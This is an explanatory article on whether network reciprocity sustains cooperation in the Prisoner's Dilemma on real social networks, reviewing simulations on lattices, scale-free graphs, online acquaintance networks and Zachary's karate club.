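# Does Network Reciprocity Hold on Real Social Networks? Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on Measured Graphs

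## The game, the networks and the rules of imitation

Network reciprocity is the idea that cooperation can survive among self-interested individuals because each interacts with only a few neighbours. Neighbouring cooperators benefit one another, and if they do well enough, others copy them. The idea took hold in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square grid and saw cooperators survive in clusters, in a game that eliminates them when everyone plays everyone. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews the three decades of simulation and mathematics that followed.

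Most of that work uses artificial graphs: grids, random graphs, small-world graphs (mostly local ties plus a few shortcuts) and scale-free graphs (a few hubs with very many ties). Its predictions include that cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above the average number of neighbours, and that hubs help cooperation. Real acquaintances don't form a grid, so the question is which of these predictions hold on the networks of email, trust, friendship and physical contact that researchers have mapped.

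Researchers use two kinds of test to study whether network reciprocity holds on real social networks. Most simulate the game on a measured network, so the ties are real but the players follow a programmed rule. A smaller number use human players. In both, the result depends on details that papers often cover only briefly, such as how players add up their payoffs, whom they copy, and what counts as success.

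### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the simplest version, the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. The table shows what one player earns, with a second common notation in brackets.

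| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c (1) | −c (S) |
| Defect | b (T) | 0 (0) |

The normalized notation sets the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, leaving two parameters, T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector. Several papers write the temptation as b, which is easily confused with the benefit b. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, convert from benefit b and cost c to this notation by dividing every payoff by b − c, so that T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c). For example, a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1 give T = 4/3 and S = −1/3.

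Payoffs given as T and S often cannot be converted back into a benefit b and a cost c. In the donation game T always equals 1 − S, but Nowak and May, and many after them, hold S at 0 or very close to it and vary T between 1 and 2. S = 0 would require a cost of zero, and then T would be 1. A theoretical threshold in b/c therefore has no exact counterpart in a simulation that varies only T.

Now suppose that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody, which theorists call a well-mixed population, and let x be the fraction who cooperate. A cooperator expects (b − c)x − c(1 − x), which simplifies to bx − c. A defector expects bx. The defector is ahead by exactly c, however many cooperators there are. The replicator equation, the standard model of such a population, makes each strategy grow in proportion to its lead over the average payoff. Here the average is bx − cx, and the equation becomes

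dx/dt = x[(bx − c) − (bx − cx)] = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperation always declines. The benefit b cancels out, so making cooperation more valuable does not prevent the decline. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, ran the equation with b = 1.8 and c = 0.3 from a start of 95% cooperators, and cooperation had almost disappeared after about 25 time units. The payoff per person falls from b − c when everyone cooperates to zero when everyone defects.

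### Six people and their ties

A network, or graph, replaces the assumption that everybody meets everybody with a fixed list of who meets whom. For example, in a network of six people, Ana, Ben and Cal all know one another, and so do Dee, Eve and Fay. The only other tie is between Ana and Dee.

A person's degree, k, is the number of ties they have. Ana and Dee have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2, so the degrees are nearly equal, with a mean of 14/6, or about 2.3. In a star, where Ana knows all five others and they know only her, one person has degree 5 and five have degree 1. This kind of inequality, with a few hubs and many people with few ties, is called degree skewness, and the mean degree alone does not show it. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a survey of network measurements, finds degree skewness in most real networks.

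The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a person's neighbours who know each other. Ana's three neighbours make three pairs, and only Ben and Cal know each other, so her coefficient is 1/3. Ben's two neighbours, Ana and Cal, know each other, so his is 1. The average over all six people is 0.78. A second, pooled definition divides three times the number of triangles in the whole network by the number of "connected triples", each of which is a person together with any two of their neighbours. Here that is 6/10, or 0.6. Averaging over people gives more weight to those with few ties, so two papers using different definitions can report very different clustering for the same data. For a network of film actors, the same survey lists 0.20 on the pooled definition and 0.78 on the averaged one.

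Ana's trio and Dee's trio are communities, meaning groups with many ties among their members and few to the rest of the network. *Community structure in social and biological networks* treats community structure as separate from clustering. Triangles can be scattered through a network without forming distinct groups.

These features tend to occur together in real data, which makes it hard to say which of them matters. Researchers usually address this with degree-preserving randomisation. For example, they might replace the ties Ben–Cal and Eve–Fay with Ben–Eve and Cal–Fay. Everyone still has the same number of ties, but both triangles are gone, so clustering falls to zero, and the number of ties between the two trios rises from one to three. On a large network, researchers make many such swaps and then run the game again. If the level of cooperation stays the same, the degrees probably explain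 it. If it changes, something about the arrangement of ties matters too, but researchers can't tell whether clustering or communities are responsible, because the swaps destroy both.

### Payoffs on a graph

On a graph, each person plays with every neighbour, using the same strategy with all of them. In the donation game, a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal cooperate while Dee, Eve and Fay defect, with b = 4 and c = 1. Ben and Cal then earn 6 each, Ana earns 5 because she also donates to Dee, Dee earns 4 from that donation, and Eve and Fay earn nothing. Every cooperator earns more than every defector, the reverse of the well-mixed case.

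Some modellers use this total and others divide it by the number of neighbours. Maciejewski and colleagues show that the choice hardly matters when everybody has the same degree, since it only changes how strongly payoffs count. It matters a good deal when degrees are unequal, because summing lets a hub build up a high score from many small payoffs. Averaging removes that advantage but also makes the game differ between players, since a gift of b adds b/2 to Ben's score but only b/3 to Ana's. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) moved step by step from sums to averages, and the advantage of scale-free graphs for cooperation shrank until it disappeared.

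Neither convention is obviously right for people. Summing payoffs assumes that people have time to play a game with every contact, whether they have five or 500.

### Rules for changing strategy

After the games come the updates, and three rules recur in the studies of measured networks.

The first rule is deterministic: each player copies the neighbour who earned the most, provided that neighbour earned more than the player did. In the example, Dee, who earned 4, copies Ana, who earned 5, and switches to cooperation. Eve and Fay copy Dee, who was defecting when she earned her 4, so they keep defecting. In the next round Ana earns 9, Dee earns 1, and Eve and Fay earn 4 each from Dee's gifts. Dee copies Ana again and keeps cooperating, while Eve and Fay have no neighbour who earned more than they did and keep defecting. From then on nothing changes, and four of the six players cooperate. If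 the benefit is lowered to 1.5, cooperation collapses from the same start. Ana earns 0 against Dee's 1.5, so she defects. Ben and Cal then see her earn 3 and defect too, so nobody cooperates after two rounds.

Players switch strategies less readily under proportional imitation. A player picks one neighbour at random, ignores that neighbour if they earned no more, and otherwise copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. *Evolutionary game theory (2009)*, a review with its own large set of simulations, divides this difference by the largest payoff gap the two players' degrees allow. In the first round, Dee has a one-in-three chance of picking Ana. The largest possible gap between them is 15, which gives Dee a 1/15 chance of then copying her, or about 2% overall. The frozen state from the previous paragraph does not stay frozen under this rule, because Dee, who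 earns 1, will eventually pick Eve or Fay, who each earn 4, and may go back to defecting.

In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth derive the replicator equation from proportional imitation in a large, well-mixed population. A simulation that uses proportional imitation on a network therefore changes only the population structure, while one in which players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff also changes the imitation rule.

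The third rule, death-birth updating, comes from biology. A random player dies and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place, each with a probability proportional to fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives the rule a social interpretation, in which a random person drops their strategy and adopts a neighbour's, favouring neighbours who do well. Unlike the other two rules, this one lets a player copy somebody who earned less. Some papers, including *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma (2014)*, keep the player's old strategy among the candidates and still call the rule death-birth. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* treats that variant as a separate rule and derives a different threshold for it, so the name alone doesn't show which rule a paper used.

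Ohtsuki and colleagues define fitness as 1 − w + wP, where P is the summed payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. If Dee dies in the first round and w = 1, Ana has fitness 5 and Eve and Fay have 0, so a cooperator is certain to take Dee's place. At w = 0.01, Ana has 1.04 and the other two have 0.99 each, so the chance of a cooperator is 34.4%, compared with 33.3% under no selection. Weak selection is the limit of small w, where payoffs make only a slight difference like this one. The justification is that one game is a small part of what affects whether people copy someone. Weak selection also makes the mathematics tractable, which is probably the larger reason for its popularity.

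A model must also specify whether players update all together, as in the copying example above, or one at a time, as in death-birth updating. Szabó and Fáth warn that the two methods produce fundamentally different patterns on a grid. Such details seldom change the outcome in a well-mixed population. According to *Evolutionary game theory*, they become crucial once the population has structure, and some apparent contradictions between published results arise only because the studies used different update rules.

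### Three meanings of "cooperation holds"

The most common measure in simulations is the share of cooperators after a long run. The simulations in *Evolutionary game theory* are typical. They start with 10,000 players, with cooperators and defectors placed at random (usually half of each), and run for 10,000 rounds of updating. For a given game, rule and starting mix, the share of cooperators is averaged over the last 1,000 rounds and over 100 repetitions.

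A weaker standard requires only that that share be above zero, but whether a population meets it depends on when the simulation stops. Under an imitation rule, players cannot revive a strategy that has died out, so a population that becomes all cooperators or all defectors stays that way. If the rule is random enough, every finite population eventually reaches one of these two states. Szabó and Fáth note that the time this takes grows very rapidly with population size, so in practice "survival" means that cooperators were still present at the end of a run.

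The mathematical work uses a third standard, the fixation probability. This is the chance that everybody ends up cooperating when a single cooperator starts in a random position among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, it would be 1/N, because everybody's strategy would eventually trace back to one of the N original players. The chance would depend on the starting position (under death-birth updating, it would be 3/14 in Ana's place and 2/14 in Ben's), but the average over the six places would be 1/6. Selection "favours" cooperation when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and the critical ratio, (b/c)*, is the benefit-to-cost ratio at which this begins.

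"Favours" is a technical term here for a weak condition. In a population of 1,000, a fixation probability of 0.0012 is enough to meet it, even though the lone cooperator's line dies out in 99.88% of attempts.

The standards can also directly contradict each other. On the six-person network with b = 4, if everybody copies the neighbour with the highest payoff and Ana's trio starts out cooperating, the network settles permanently at 67% cooperators, so cooperation does well by the first two standards. But the fixation probability is zero, because a lone cooperator anywhere on that network pays for gifts, gets none back, sees a defector better off and defects in the next round.

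Strength of selection makes a similar difference. In Wang and colleagues' simulations on a 100-by-100 grid, a population under weak selection quickly drifts to all of one type, so a fixation probability describes the outcome well. When selection is ten times stronger, the two types coexist and their shares fluctuate around a steady level, which a long-run share describes well.

*A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure (2018)* adds mutation, so that lost strategies can reappear. It proves that when mutation is very rare, a lone cooperator has a better chance of taking over than a lone defector exactly when cooperators are more common in the long run than mutation alone would make them. The result holds on any graph, but it does not cover a simulation that starts with half the population cooperating, introduces no mutants and stops after a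 set number of rounds.

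## What the theory predicts on lattices, small-world, random and scale-free graphs

The predictions we can test on measured networks come mostly from simulations. The simplest case is Nowak and May's 1992 grid. A short calculation shows why cooperators survive there, and why only in a narrow range of payoffs.

### How a cluster holds its border

Each player on the grid has the eight surrounding players as neighbours. After every round, it copies the strategy of whoever earned the most among those eight and itself. This rule involves no chance, so the outcome depends only on the starting pattern and the payoffs, as Nowak explains in his textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics*.

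If S = 0 and cooperators fill the left half of a large grid and defectors the right half, a cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind, and earns 5. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. Border defectors see both scores, so they switch to cooperation if 3T is less than 5, or T is below about 1.67. Border cooperators also see a cooperator one step back who earns 8, so they defect only if 3T exceeds 8, or T is above about 2.67. The border doesn't move when T is between these two values.

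A lone cooperator has no such protection, so cooperation usually drops sharply at the start of a simulation with randomly placed players and recovers only from places where a few cooperators happened to start side by side.

Cooperators lose ground more easily at corners than along straight borders. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5T, which is more than even an interior cooperator's 8 once T passes 1.6. So for T between 1.6 and 1.67, cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors advance at corners, and the pattern keeps shifting. Nowak and May also had every player play against itself, which adds 1 to each cooperator's score and moves the two limits to 1.8 and 2. Masuda and Aihara, in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, also give 1.8 to 2 as the range for the chaotic fluctuations that Nowak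 and May discovered.

If S is not zero, the border cooperator earns 5 + 3S, and cooperators advance if T < S + 5/3. According to EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive simulations, this is roughly the limit for clusters to survive, and noise in the copying or in the grid tends to lower it. In the donation game, a border cooperator earns 5b − 8c and a border defector earns 3b, so cooperators advance if b/c is above 4. The better-known rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours, which holds for death-birth updating under weak selection, would require b/c above 8 on this grid.

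### Shortcuts and random ties

A grid has many triangles but no shortcuts between distant places, and real acquaintance networks have both. Abramson and Kuperman (2001) therefore moved the game to small-world networks. They started from a regular neighbourhood and replaced a fraction of each player's ties with ties to people chosen at random from the whole population. The players had no memory of earlier rounds and imitated others. This rewiring also gives some players more neighbours than others, which can change cooperation on its own.

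Masuda and Aihara avoided this side effect by rewiring so that every player kept exactly eight ties. They placed 3,600 players on a ring or a 60-by-60 grid, rewired a proportion p of the ties, and had each player copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. On the ring, full rewiring cuts the average distance between two players from about 225 steps to about 4, and the clustering coefficient from 0.64 to 0.002. The distance falls first, so rewiring only a few ties shortens paths but leaves most triangles intact.

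The results on small-world graphs depend on the temptation T. Whatever the rewiring probability p, nearly everybody ends up cooperating when T is low, and cooperators die out when T is high. In between, roughly from 1.3 to 2.3, more rewiring means fewer cooperators, because clusters of cooperators need triangles and rewiring breaks them up.

At T = 1.7, starting from half cooperators, populations with more shortcuts settled faster but at a lower level of cooperation. A lightly rewired network reached slightly less cooperation than the unrewired one in much less time, and Masuda and Aihara call small-world networks optimal in this limited sense. Shortcuts speed up the spread of whichever strategy is winning, which at T = 3 was defection.

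A fully rewired network in which everybody has the same number of ties is a random regular graph. In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, ties fall between random pairs, so the number per person varies a little around the mean. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues note in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* that cooperation is clearly higher on Erdős–Rényi graphs than on random regular ones. Both have almost no clustering, so the advantage has to come from the differences in the number of ties.

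### The scale-free result

In 2005, Santos and Pacheco studied an extreme case of this inequality using the Barabási–Albert model, in which a network grows one player at a time. Each newcomer forms a fixed number of ties to existing players, choosing them with probability proportional to the number of ties they already have. Early players become hubs, and the share of players with k ties falls off as k⁻³.

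The rest of the design was conventional, with 10,000 players, summed payoffs, proportional imitation, S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, repeated the simulations with a mean degree of 4 and confirmed the main finding that cooperation stays high at every value of T. On regular graphs, by contrast, cooperation almost disappears when T exceeds about 1.2, judging by Szolnoki and colleagues' comparison.

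Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, then varied S as well as T and compared four populations. In the first, everybody met everybody. The second was a random graph with nearly equal degrees. The other two were a scale-free Barabási–Albert graph and the same graph randomised with each node's degree preserved. The last three had a mean degree of 4. Each simulation began with half the players cooperating, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

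Cooperators died out across the Prisoner's Dilemma range when everybody met everybody. They survived in part of the range on the random graph and in a larger part on the randomised scale-free graph. On the intact Barabási–Albert graph, they dominated at every T as long as S was not too far below zero. The results held for populations of up to 100,000 and did not change much when players updated one at a time. With only about 100 players, chance effects prevented a clear result, so tests on small measured networks may also be inconclusive.

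The two scale-free graphs differ only in who is tied to whom. In the Barabási–Albert model, the oldest players have the most ties and tend to be tied to one another, and randomisation removes that tendency. So the number of ties per player is not enough to predict the level of cooperation, even on scale-free graphs.

### Two hubs with twenty followers each

A small example shows the effect of hubs. Hubs A and B are neighbours, and each has 20 followers with no other ties, so both hubs have 21 ties. A cooperates, B defects, and half of each hub's followers cooperate at the start. T is 1.5 and S is 0. The table gives the hubs' payoffs under several assumptions.

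| Situation | Hub A (cooperates) | A's followers | Hub B (defects) | B's followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, summed payoffs | 10 | 1 if cooperating, 1.5 if defecting | 16.5 | 0 |
| Later, summed payoffs | 20 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Start, averaged payoffs | 0.48 | 1 or 1.5 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Start, summed, each tie costs 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 or 1 | 6 | −0.5 |

With summed payoffs, the defecting hub B starts ahead of the cooperating hub A, 16.5 to 10. The largest possible payoff gap is 21 × 1.5 = 31.5, so under proportional imitation each of B's cooperating followers has a 52% chance of copying B in the first round, and each of A's defecting followers has a 27% chance of copying A. After one round, on average, A has almost 13 cooperating followers and earns about 12.7. B has fewer than five and earns about 8.6, because the followers who copied it no longer cooperate.

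Eventually all of A's followers cooperate and all of B's defect. A then earns 20, while B earns only the 1.5 it takes from A. Each time B compares itself with A, it has a 59% chance of switching to cooperation. B picks A for comparison once in 21 rounds on average, so the switch takes about 36 rounds.

B's followers do not automatically switch with it. B now earns 1 from its tie with A and nothing from its 20 defecting followers. Each follower earns 1.5 from B, so they have no reason to copy it, and B may soon copy one of them and defect again. Ties between hubs matter so much partly because they can change this. If B had ties with two cooperating hubs, it would earn 2, enough for followers to start copying it, and each one that did would add 1 to B's payoff.

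Szolnoki and colleagues recorded the whole sequence in a run at T = 1.5. Cooperation levelled off and stayed level until about step 16,000, when the last defecting hub adopted the strategy of a cooperating hub. The defectors around it soon switched too, and overall cooperation rose quickly.

The example also explains why Santos and colleagues found a negative S to be a greater threat to cooperation than a high T. If S were −0.1, the newly converted hub would earn 2 from the other hubs and lose 2 to its 20 defecting followers. Its total payoff would be zero, so its followers would not copy it. Raising T gives a defecting hub more to lose when its followers copy it, whereas lowering S directly reduces a cooperating hub's payoff in proportion to the number of defectors around it.

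Many simulations set S at 0, the value in the Prisoner's Dilemma range most favorable to cooperators. In a donation game with T = 1.5, S would be −0.5.

### Summed payoffs and the cost of a tie

The hub's advantage depends on adding up its payoffs. If players compare average payoffs instead, A starts with 0.48, less than any of its followers. It then has about a one-in-three chance of defecting in the first round, almost entirely because it may copy a defecting follower who earned 1.5. With summed payoffs, the chance was about 1%.

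Szolnoki and colleagues saw the same reversal on full-sized networks with a mean degree of 4. With summed payoffs, cooperation dominated for every T between 1 and 2, hubs hardly ever changed strategy, and strategies spread from players with many ties to players with few. With fully averaged payoffs, cooperators were nearly extinct above T = 1.2, and strategies spread only from players with few ties. When payoffs were very nearly averages, cooperators still occupied most of the hubs even though cooperation had fallen in the rest of the population, but they lost these positions too often for cooperation to spread from them.

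Summed payoffs are doubtful both because time is limited and because every tie takes effort to maintain. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) keeps summed payoffs but subtracts a cost h for every game played. At h = 0.5 (bottom row of the table), A loses 10.5 over its 21 ties, earns less than its followers, and can no longer spread its strategy to them.

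Masuda compared Barabási–Albert graphs of 5,000 players with random regular graphs, both with a mean degree of 8. On the regular graphs, the cost h made no difference because it was the same for every player. On the scale-free graphs, the hubs helped cooperation as long as h was below 0.24, roughly a quarter of what each player earns from mutual cooperation. The scale-free graphs did better only up to T = 1.4 at h = 0.3 and only up to T = 1.1 at h = 0.6, and they had no advantage at h = 1. The donation game gave qualitatively the same results.

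When costs were very high (h of 2 or more), about half the players still cooperated after 5,000 rounds, whatever the value of T. That was the share Masuda had started with, and it could be mistaken for lasting cooperation when the population had barely begun to change. Players with few ties lost the least, so they kept their original strategies, in some cases for more than 300,000 rounds.

Tomassini and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing in a well-mixed population, because everybody's score rises equally. On a network with summed payoffs, a constant β adds βk to the score of a player with k ties, so hub A would gain 20β more than one of its followers. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, which amounts to Masuda's cost of 1, cooperation fell. When they added 5, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with widespread defection. The zero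 point of the payoffs is usually chosen for convenience, but here it affects the result, and there is no obvious way to measure it for a real friendship.

I would put this objection ahead of the others, but the scale-free result has further limits.

*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* concludes that results on Barabási–Albert graphs depend strongly on the dynamics of the game, which include the copying rule. In an example from Tomassini and colleagues, all players copied their highest-payoff neighbour at once. Average cooperation was still high, but in about a fifth of 40 runs at T = 1.8 it never recovered from its initial fall. A single defecting hub surrounded by cooperators could convert all of them in one round and start a cascade. When players updated one at a time, the hub's payoff fell before everyone had copied it, and cooperation was steadier and higher.

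Dependence on hubs also makes cooperation vulnerable. Tomassini and colleagues let populations settle, then switched one to five cooperating hubs to defection. Under proportional imitation at T = 1.8, about one run in six did not return to its earlier level of cooperation within 6,000 rounds. Switching a few randomly chosen players had no lasting effect.

Mean degree, the average number of ties per person, also limits cooperation. Most of these simulations use graphs with a mean degree of four to eight, far fewer ties than many people have. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, report that in their model, unequal degrees cannot sustain cooperation at a high mean degree unless players can also change whom they are tied to.

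### Clustering and ties between hubs

Large Barabási–Albert graphs have almost no clustering, so they are a poor model of friendship networks, where clustering is usually high. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, added triangles without changing the degree distribution. They used Holme and Kim's growth model, in which a newcomer links to one player as in the Barabási–Albert model and then, with an adjustable probability, to that player's neighbours. Raising this probability increased the average clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.65, while hubs were still no more likely than chance to be linked to other hubs.

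With the highest clustering, almost everyone cooperated up to a temptation to defect of T = 2, and cooperation then collapsed between 2 and 2.5. Without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as T rose, but a few cooperators survived at values of T where none remained in the clustered networks. Clustering therefore raised cooperation over most of the range but made its loss more abrupt.

Assenza and colleagues attribute both effects to ties among a hub's followers. Two cooperating followers who know each other still earn something from their own tie if the hub defects, so they depend less on the hub. In unclustered networks, defection spreads first to players with few or moderate numbers of ties and last to the largest hubs, so cooperation declines gradually. In highly clustered networks, once defection starts to spread, it reaches players of every degree. The simulations are consistent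 with this explanation but do not separate it from the other effects of adding triangles.

In both kinds of network, hubs were the most likely to cooperate and players with an intermediate number of ties were the least likely. Players with very few ties often had a cooperating hub as a neighbour and copied it. A test on a measured network should therefore measure cooperation across the whole range of degrees, since a simple correlation with degree could miss the low cooperation at intermediate degrees.

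Two studies disagree about how well cooperation survives on unclustered Barabási–Albert graphs, which affects how far the clustering result can be trusted. Assenza and colleagues found that cooperation declined steadily from T = 1, while Szolnoki and colleagues found it dominant up to T = 2. Mean degree was 6 in the first study and 4 in the second, but run length may also have contributed to the difference. Assenza and colleagues stopped a run once the share of cooperators was steady, which could happen soon after 5,000 rounds, whereas the decisive change in the run that Szolnoki and colleagues describe came at about step 16,000. If run length did matter, some of the apparent benefit of clustering is that cooperation gets established sooner.

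According to *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018), high clustering in a scale-free network implies a hidden space in which linked players tend to be close together. Cooperators form groups in that space, and these groups protect them much as the borders of clusters do on a grid.

Ties between hubs have a separate effect. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, randomised Barabási–Albert graphs of 4,000 players while preserving each player's degree. Cooperation fell below its level on the intact graphs but stayed above that on Erdős–Rényi graphs. On the intact graphs, the players who never stopped cooperating formed one connected group around the hubs. After randomisation, they were often split into several groups, and there were fewer of them than even on Erdős–Rényi graphs.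 For T between 1.2 and 1.9, most players kept changing strategy and supplied most of the cooperation. The same overall level of cooperation can therefore come from a stable core of cooperators or from players who keep changing strategy.

### How far the models resemble social networks

Tomassini and colleagues regard scale-free models as a useful extreme case but a poor model of most social networks. In real networks, the share of people with very many ties often falls off faster than a power law predicts, so the largest hubs are smaller. Real networks also have more clustering, contain communities, and have ties that change over time. The models' growth rule is also questionable, because newcomers can attach to a hub without either side giving anything up. In effect, the simulations place players on a finished network that already suits cooperation.

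Santos and colleagues report that cooperation on networks with smaller hubs is between the levels found on fully scale-free graphs and on graphs whose nodes have nearly equal numbers of neighbors, although they did not print those results. This suggests that hubs moderately help cooperation on real networks, but it doesn't account for the clustering and communities that occur alongside them.

The simulations lead to these predictions for measured networks:

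- **Unequal degrees:** With summed payoffs and S at or near 0, cooperation should survive at higher temptations than on a regular graph with the same mean degree. The largest hubs should be the last to defect.
- **Payoff accounting:** Averaging payoffs, or charging for each tie, should remove most of that advantage. If cooperation stays high anyway, hubs are probably not the cause.
- **Clustering:** Of two networks with similar degrees, the more clustered one should keep more cooperators at moderate temptations and lose them more suddenly.
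- **Who is tied to whom:** Degree-preserving randomisation should reduce cooperation where the original network had many triangles or many ties between hubs.
- **Number of ties:** Cooperation should be harder to sustain as mean degree rises. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, the simplest version of this prediction requires b/c to exceed the mean degree.
- **Losses to defectors:** Making S more negative should damage cooperation more than an equal rise in T, especially where cooperators depend on hubs.

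## Online acquaintances and a karate club: cooperation that jumps between levels

Those predictions assume that cooperation settles at some level. Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003), in *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, ran Nowak and May's game on three online networks and one small offline one. Cooperation often held steady for long stretches and then jumped to a different level instead of settling.

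### The four networks

Pussokram.com was a Swedish dating and friendship site for teenagers and young adults. Holme, Edling and Liljeros describe 512 days of its logs in *Structure and Time-Evolution of an Internet Dating Community*, and judge from the guest books that most pairs in contact were strangers offline. Nioki.com was a French-language site for teenagers, and Smith analysed its users' contact lists in *Instant Messaging as a Scale-Free Network*. Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002) built the email network in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* from 112 days of server logs at Kiel University. The fourth network, Zachary's karate club, is a standard small example in network research and records which of a university club's 34 members met each other outside the club in the early 1970s.

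| Network | People | Ties | Mean degree | Meaning of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pussokram.com | 29,341 | 115,684 | 7.9 | Any contact on the site |
| nioki.com | 50,259 | 239,452 | 9.5 | One user is on the other's contact list |
| Email | 40,346 | 58,224 | 2.9 | An email between two addresses |
| Karate club | 34 | 78 | 4.6 | Contact outside the club |

Ebel and colleagues' own network has 59,912 addresses. Holme and colleagues don't explain why theirs is smaller, though the mean degree is almost the same.

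Degrees are very unequal in all three online networks, but two of them have few triangles. The dating site's pooled clustering coefficient is 0.006, the same as in randomised copies, and nioki.com's is 0.0065. (Smith's figure for nioki.com, averaged over users, is 0.33, an unusually large gap between the two definitions.) Clustering therefore probably does little to protect cooperators on these two sites.

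### The rule and the random flips

The game has S = 0, T between 1 and 2, and summed payoffs. All players update simultaneously by copying their highest-earning neighbour. Each player also has a small chance of doing the opposite of what this rule prescribes, which the paper calls a mutation. The printed runs use T from 1.3 to 1.7 and mutation rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 29 people on the dating site mutate each round.

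On a regular grid, this game produces small fluctuations and rapid alternation, mostly with a period of two rounds. On the measured networks, Holme and colleagues saw long plateaus, brief spikes up or down, and sudden steps between plateaus. Histograms of the share of cooperators over 100 million rounds, at T = 1.35 and a mutation rate of 0.001, had several distinct peaks.

For a given T, the mutation rate didn't affect the position or relative height of the peaks, although more mutation added noise. Many short runs gave the same histogram as one long run. The peaks are therefore characteristic of the network.

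Defectors earn comparatively well on the low plateaus. A defector earns T from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from the others, so dividing the defectors' total payoff by T gives the number of ties between a cooperator and a defector. On the dating site, these ties made up about 40% of the total when cooperation was low. Even so, about 95% of the cooperators belonged to a single connected group. They had plenty of contact with one another, but many defectors exploited the best-connected cooperators.

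### The karate club, round by round

The karate club is small enough to work through by hand. Holme and colleagues show two consecutive rounds from a run at T = 1.4 and a mutation rate of 0.01. The payoffs they report match the published list of the club's ties, in which members are numbered from 1 to 34. The instructor and the administrator have the most ties but no tie with each other.

| Member | Ties | First round | Second round |
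|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor (1) | 16 | Cooperates, earns 16 | Cooperates, earns 16 |
| Member 3 | 10 | Cooperates, earns 6 | Cooperates, earns 10 |
| Administrator (34) | 17 | Defects, earns 5.6 | Defects, earns 12.6 |
| Member 33 | 12 | Defects, earns 4.2 | Cooperates, earns 4 |
| Member 31 | 4 | Defects, earns 2.8 | Cooperates, earns 3 |

In the first round, 20 members cooperate. Member 33 is tied to both member 3 and the administrator, sees that a payoff of 6 is higher than 5.6, and switches to cooperation. Members 10, 28 and 29 do the same. Member 31 also switches, copying a different cooperator who earned 8.

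All five new cooperators are tied to the administrator, who now exploits nine people instead of four and earns 12.6. Member 3's payoff has risen only to 10, so the five copy the administrator and defect again. The club returns to 20 cooperators and keeps alternating between 20 and 25 until a mutation interrupts the cycle.

The remaining cooperators keep cooperating because of the instructor. All his contacts cooperate in both rounds, so he earns 16, more than the administrator ever does. The four members who know both men therefore keep copying the instructor.

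Suppose the administrator switches to cooperation in the first round. He earns 4 from his four cooperating contacts, while member 33 earns 5.6, partly by defecting against him. He then copies member 33 and goes back to defecting. One round later, only one member, who has two ties, is acting differently than they would have without the switch.

If he switches to cooperation in the second round, he has nine cooperating contacts and earns 9, more than any remaining defector. The remaining defectors all have ties with him, so they copy him, and the whole club cooperates in the next round. Depending on the round, his switch either leads the whole club to cooperate or has almost no effect.

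Member 31 has only four ties but can also change the outcome. If this member flips in the first round, the administrator gains a fifth cooperating contact and earns 7, more than member 3's 6. After that, nobody else switches, and the alternation stops with 21 cooperators.

The cycle also depends on the payoffs. Member 3 must earn more than the administrator in the first round (6 > 4T) and less in the second (10 < 9T), so T must be between about 1.11 and 1.5. Member 3 also has four defecting contacts in the first round. At T = 1.4, losing just over 0.1 to each of them would end the cycle, and in a donation game with the same T, the loss to each would be 0.4.

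The club spent most of its time with almost no cooperators, so these rounds are not typical. A lone cooperator soon defects again, so the club leaves that state only when several linked members flip at about the same time. This is rare because a flip happens only about once every three rounds.

### Which players can move a large network

Holme and colleagues ran a similar test on a large network. They stopped the game at four moments, each on a different plateau, and switched off mutation. They then flipped one player's strategy at a time and let the game settle.

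Only a few flips led to a different plateau, and single flips from a given starting point could not reach all the other plateaus. The players whose flips had the largest effects all had at least 111 ties. But having many ties did not guarantee a large effect, since on average only 5.5 of the ten best-connected players were among the ten with the largest effects. With no flips, the share of cooperators moved by at most 0.008.

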